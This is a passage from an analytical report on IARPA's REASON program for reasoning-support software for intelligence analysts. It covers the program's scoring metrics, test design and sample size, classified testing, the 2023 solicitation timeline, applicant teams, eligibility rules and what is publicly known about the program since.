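Some applicants had questioned the separate scoring of evidence and reasoning, since each task depends on the other. Separate scoring shows which part of a system failed, and IARPA said that the reasoning problems would include citations for the evidence. But a test team working only from the Ardia draft and its citations would not list the most serious flaw, the missing build-ups of 2013 and 2017. A system that found them in the corpus would depend on IARPA's promise about unlisted findings. With that promise, IARPA's reply is good enough, especially since the task area 3 tests would show how well the parts worked together.

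### Scoring the comments

The comments would get their own Reasoning Comment Quality score, based on whether raters judged them correct, appropriate and clear. An applicant pointed out that elsewhere the BAA asked for comments that were actionable, understandable and useful, and asked how IARPA would turn such abstract terms into a score. A comment such as "The report mentions only one earlier build-up" is correct and clear but not actionable, because it doesn't tell the analyst what to do about it. Another applicant asked for earlier research that had used the score. IARPA cited none and promised guidelines at kickoff or shortly afterwards.

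Applicants complained that companies could not confidently propose credible approaches while the explanation and comment scores were undefined. They asked IARPA to postpone the deadline until it had defined the scores, and IARPA refused.

The refusal had some justification, since all applicants lacked the same information and the winners would get the test plan at or near the start. But the BAA required proposals to describe "the technical approach to meeting Program metrics", which is hard to do when a metric is little more than a name. A page of provisional definitions would have helped applicants without causing delay.

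### The final exam

A system could score well on all these tests and still be useless, for instance if analysts found its comments tiresome and stopped reading them. Each phase therefore included a final exam in which individuals, not teams, would write reports with the system's help. Raters would give each report a Report Quality Score.

The score covered six of the nine tradecraft standards in the intelligence community's directive: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. It left out relevance to the reader, changes from earlier judgments and the use of visual material. These omissions are reasonable because comments on evidence and reasoning would do little to improve those areas.

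Accuracy is the hardest of the six to rate. If a report says that Ardia will very likely invade within three months, raters must wait three months to learn whether it did, and even then they cannot tell from one outcome whether the probability was right. If a report makes no forecast, they may never learn whether it was accurate. IARPA did not explain in its answers how raters would deal with this.

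To show that the comments helped, the test team had to compare the reports with others written without them. One applicant mentioned "control conditions" and doubted that there would be enough reports for statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real improvement. IARPA answered that individuals would do the work and that the test plan would cover the rest. It didn't mention the control group or how many people would take part, and it didn't name a score that a system had to reach in any of its answers.

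The applicant was right to worry about sample size. If the comments improved reports by half a standard deviation, a respectable effect, the test team would need about 64 people writing with the system and 64 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing four performers' systems against one shared control group would require 320 writers and 320 graded reports. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. Testing individuals instead of teams helps, because ten people working alone produce ten results rather than one. The test team could also reduce the number of people needed by having each person write one report with comments and another without. But IARPA's reply did not answer the applicant's question about whether the numbers would be adequate.

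If the control group had no good way to search the corpus, better reports from the writers using the system might show only that search is useful.

### Tests on classified documents

IARPA also planned to test the systems on classified material, because software that does well with newspaper articles may do badly with intercepted messages or reports from human sources. All of the performers' own work would be unclassified. The test team would run each system in a classified environment that closely resembled the unclassified one and, where necessary, retrain it on secret data with scripts from the performer.

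When applicants asked how large the classified collection was and whether it resembled the public one, IARPA would not say. It also left the limit on retraining time until kickoff. Applicants therefore had to plan how their software would adapt without this information.

Performers would get detailed results from the unclassified tests. IARPA's replies made clear that they would get only "actionable summary level unclassified feedback" from the classified tests, even if they had staff with security clearances. A programmer could act on a remark that the system kept missing evidence in very short reports, but could do little after learning only that a score fell by 20 percent. More specific feedback may reveal more about the classified documents, so some loss of detail is unavoidable.

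IARPA was less helpful to an applicant who asked whether a performer could work with government experts in a secure facility if its software had trouble during setup. It repeated the paragraph about summary feedback. The question was fair, because an installation fault could produce low scores that could be mistaken for poor reasoning. The test team could have checked for this by first running the unclassified problems in the classified environment. If the scores matched the earlier ones, any later drop would come from the documents. IARPA did not say whether it planned to do this.

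## The solicitation, the phases and the management of the program

IARPA needed outside teams to build all this, and it recruited them in a little under six months. The dates were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2022 | IARPA issues a program sheet with the performers and test partners still "TBD" |
| December 14, 2022 | IARPA announces a meeting for possible applicants, the Proposers' Day |
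| January 11, 2023 | Proposers' Day |
| March 20 | IARPA and the Army Research Office release the BAA |
| April 3 | Last day for questions |
| April 5 | An amended BAA replaces the first |
| April 12 | IARPA issues its answers to 168 questions |
| April 14 | A third amendment supplies a missing form |
| May 8 | Proposals due |

### The teams IARPA wanted

IARPA's *REASON Proposers' Day* (2022) gave applicants four weeks' notice of the meeting, and registration closed on January 6. People could attend near Washington or online. Each organization could send only one person to the venue, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA to host REASON Proposers’ Day*, though IARPA might make an exception for professors at the same university.

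IARPA used the day to present the program, take questions and help applicants find partners. Harvard University's *IARPA REASON Proposer's Day Registration Deadline* told researchers that they could give a very short presentation, called a "lightning talk", or submit a statement of up to five pages on what they could do. IARPA might post the statement on its website.

Most applicants would need partners because IARPA wanted an unusual mix of skills, and few organizations employ both logicians and systems engineers. DefenseScoop listed 14 fields from the program's technical description. They included natural language processing and systems integration, as one would expect for a software project, but also applied epistemology (how people ought to form beliefs in practice), informal logic (the study of arguments in ordinary language), psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits)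 and experimental design. *Funding for Work on Technologies to Improve Reasoning in Government Intelligence*, an item on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, publicized the program and mentioned Rieber's past as a philosopher.

IARPA required every applicant to cover all three task areas. The comments depended on the other two tasks, so separate contracts would have left IARPA to fit together components from companies that had never worked with one another. But under this rule, a group with an excellent method for finding contrary evidence could not take part unless it found partners for the other tasks.

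IARPA's *REASON Teaming Information* lists 28 organizations seeking partners, with the skills each could offer and those it lacked. Twelve of them, all companies, were looking for experts in argumentation, informal logic and related philosophy. Duke University, by contrast, offered philosophy and rational choice theory and sought software engineers, language-processing specialists and psychologists. Seventeen of the 28 wanted people with experience in intelligence analysis, which suggests that many knew little about analysts' daily work.

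### Who presented in January 2023

IARPA's program page lists 30 lightning talks, plus written statements from 11 organizations or individuals who did not give a talk. The speakers came from large contractors and consulting firms such as Accenture, Jacobs and Guidehouse, from the research institute SRI, and from universities including Penn State, Notre Dame and the City University of New York. Some had worked on argumentation for years. The Centre for Argument Technology at the University of Dundee in Scotland gave a talk, as did a researcher from George Mason University, where a team had built Co-Arg for the earlier CREATE program. Syracuse University, which had built TRACE, was also looking for partners.

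The list of speakers is a good guide to who was interested in January 2023, but it is not a list of performers. The talks took place more than two months before the BAA came out, and a speaker might later have decided not to apply, or have applied and lost. A team could also win without having given a talk.

IARPA expected to choose more than one team. Rieber told DefenseScoop that it looks for "a diversity of approaches" and often funds several ways of solving the same problem. One team might train a language model on examples of good and bad reasoning, while another might convert the draft into an explicit diagram of claims and evidence, as Co-Arg's users had done by hand. The problem was unsolved in early 2023, and nobody could have said with much confidence which approach would work better. By funding both, IARPA could compare them on the same challenge problems and would still have one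 if the other failed.

DefenseScoop wrote that the teams would not be competing against one another. They would not be racing for a single prize, but one team's discoveries could lower another's evidence score. In its April answers, IARPA said that performers did not have to share the data they brought to the program.

### The Army's part

The Army Research Office, which funds scientific research at universities and companies, issued the BAA "in partnership with" IARPA, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA*. An Army contracting office in North Carolina ran the solicitation, and the official notice listed Rieber and a member of that office's staff as contacts.

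IARPA defined the problem and supplied the program manager. The Army office formally invited proposals and would negotiate with the applicants the government selected.

IARPA has used this arrangement for very different research. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for Targeted Evaluation of Ionizing Radiation Exposure (TEI-REX)* came from the same contracting office, again in partnership with IARPA. A Navy center acted on IARPA's behalf for the *Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses (ReSCIND) Program* (2023), a cybersecurity program whose call came out three weeks after REASON's. So the Army's name on the REASON announcement does not mean that the Army asked for the software or would be the first to use it.

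The arrangement caused some confusion. The first version of the BAA contained two sets of instructions for preparing a proposal, one for proposals submitted through IARPA's website and another, with different forms and a different outline, for proposals sent by email. Yet the BAA said that IARPA would not consider a technical proposal sent by email. One applicant guessed that one set was meant for the Army and the other for IARPA. The BAA also had smaller mistakes. It gave the page limit as 21 in one place, while the limits for the parts added up to 20, and it required a summary of three charts but gave examples of only two.

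### What the amendments changed

The amended BAA of April 5 replaced the original. According to IARPA's notice, the changes included:

- an updated period of performance, meaning the time the work would take;
- revised rules on who could apply;
- new sections on conflicts of interest, multiple submissions and US academic institutions;
- more pages for the proposal, and more information to put in them;
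- reorganized Army instructions, with a list of the Army forms that applicants had to include.

Most of the amendment's changes were administrative, and nothing in the notice suggests that IARPA changed the three task areas or how it would score them. IARPA answered 22 of the 168 questions by referring applicants to the new text. But the deadline for questions had passed two days before that text appeared, so applicants could not ask about the new sections in the formal round.

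One of the Army forms was still missing from the amended version. The third amendment, on April 14, included a copy of the form and directions for finding it, according to IARPA's notice of that date.

Applicants who tried to register on IARPA's submission website had also found that REASON was not listed. IARPA promised to add it in the week of April 10. When the answers came out on April 12, applicants had 26 days left. A large contractor with a proposals department could meet that schedule more easily than a philosopher and two computer scientists at different universities, the sort of team IARPA had hoped to bring together.

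### Who could apply

Universities (including foreign ones), nonprofit organizations and companies were eligible. Applicants asked about particular cases, such as Chinese citizens with US green cards and British citizens working in South Korea. IARPA referred them to the eligibility rules and told them they were responsible for complying with export controls. When someone asked whether funding was capped, IARPA referred to the instructions for cost proposals without giving a figure.

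Teams that wanted to use their own data also had to submit a privacy plan. One applicant had worked with other intelligence agencies that restricted the use of Twitter posts because they involved Americans, and asked whether REASON would do the same. IARPA told the applicant to follow the requirements for the plan. IARPA encouraged teams to run their own experiments with human subjects but did not require them to. The test team would obtain the ethics approvals for the official tests.

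IARPA barred the Department of Energy's national laboratories from performer teams. The government owns these laboratories and contractors run them. IARPA explained in the BAA that they have "a special relationship with the Government", which gives them access to privileged or proprietary information and to government equipment. A laboratory that had seen a rival's confidential plans or could use government equipment would have an unfair advantage over a university or a small company.

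The question that prompted this answer involved a small business that wanted to use laboratory resources offered free of charge to small businesses by a state program. The applicant understood that people from federal laboratories might serve on the test team, and asked whether its partner could work with other staff at such a laboratory if a barrier separated them from the testers.

IARPA repeated the rule without answering either point. The rule clearly barred a laboratory from being a team member, but it is less clear whether it barred a team from using a laboratory's equipment under a program open to other small businesses. The second point is more troubling because, even with a barrier, a laboratory that helped one performer while its staff graded all of them would give the others a reason to distrust the scores. For that reason, a cautious applicant would have done without the free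 help.

The same problem could arise with a private company. One asked whether it could join a performer team and also bid to provide the test platform. IARPA referred it to the new section on organizational conflicts of interest, which required applicants to notify the government of any potential conflict, but did not say yes or no. A flat no would have been simple and easy to defend, because the test team was supposed to be independent and whoever runs the test platform may learn things about the problems that the other performers don't know. Case-by-case review does have merits, since a company may have two divisions that never share information.

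### Two phases, not three

In January 2023, DefenseScoop reported that REASON's first phase would last 24 months and its second 18. The total is three and a half years, which IARPA described that month as "nearly four years". The amended BAA updated the period of performance, so these lengths may not be final.

The number of phases is more certain. IARPA's answers to applicants' questions, which cite the amended BAA, refer to two phases. One applicant who had the BAA also described a schedule in a question that ran from Phase 1 straight into Phase 2. Cooper (2023) reported three phases in GovCon Wire the day after the BAA appeared. A later change cannot explain the difference, because applicants had to submit their questions before the amendment came out. Cooper's figure is almost certainly a mistake, like the article's count of challenge problems, and may come from confusing the phases with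 the three task areas.

IARPA told applicants that there would be no gap between the phases. The applicant who asked was worried about money, because a team that waits a month or more for its next contract must still pay its staff or risk losing them. The applicant also asked for the date of the "go/no-go" decision, when IARPA would decide whether to continue into Phase 2. IARPA's reply did not give one, so applicants had to budget for Phase 2 without knowing when they would learn whether it would happen.

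### After May 2023

Very little is public about what happened after proposals were submitted. No announcement of a REASON contract or kickoff meeting has been found, nor has any research paper that acknowledges funding from the program.

As of August 2026, IARPA's program page named no performers or test team and still described their work in the future tense, much as IARPA's program sheet had in November 2022. The page lists the solicitation as "closed", which means only that IARPA is no longer accepting proposals. That status doesn't show whether the program ever started.

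If work began in the fall of 2023 and kept to the schedule reported that January, Phase 1 would have ended in the fall of 2025 and Phase 2 would run until the spring of 2027. Work could easily have started later. IARPA released the ReSCIND call in April 2023, and WashingtonExec's *GrammaTech Wins IARPA Contract for Cyberpsychology-Informed Defenses* (2024) reported an award under that program the following March. If REASON took as long to go from call to award, it would continue well into 2027.

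The details of the ReSCIND award came from GrammaTech, the company that had won the contract. They don't show whether IARPA funded REASON, but a company that prefers not to advertise its work for intelligence agencies can choose not to announce an award. The lack of press releases about REASON is therefore weak evidence that there were no awards.

The lack of papers is somewhat stronger evidence, because university researchers who had started on REASON in late 2023 would normally have published something by now. George Mason's team described Co-Arg in print the year after CREATE began. But researchers can credit IARPA in a paper without naming the program, and a team made up only of companies might publish nothing at all. IARPA may have funded several teams that have worked without publicity, or it may have funded none, which an agency is free to do after a broad agency announcement. The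 lack of papers therefore does not show that IARPA cancelled the program.
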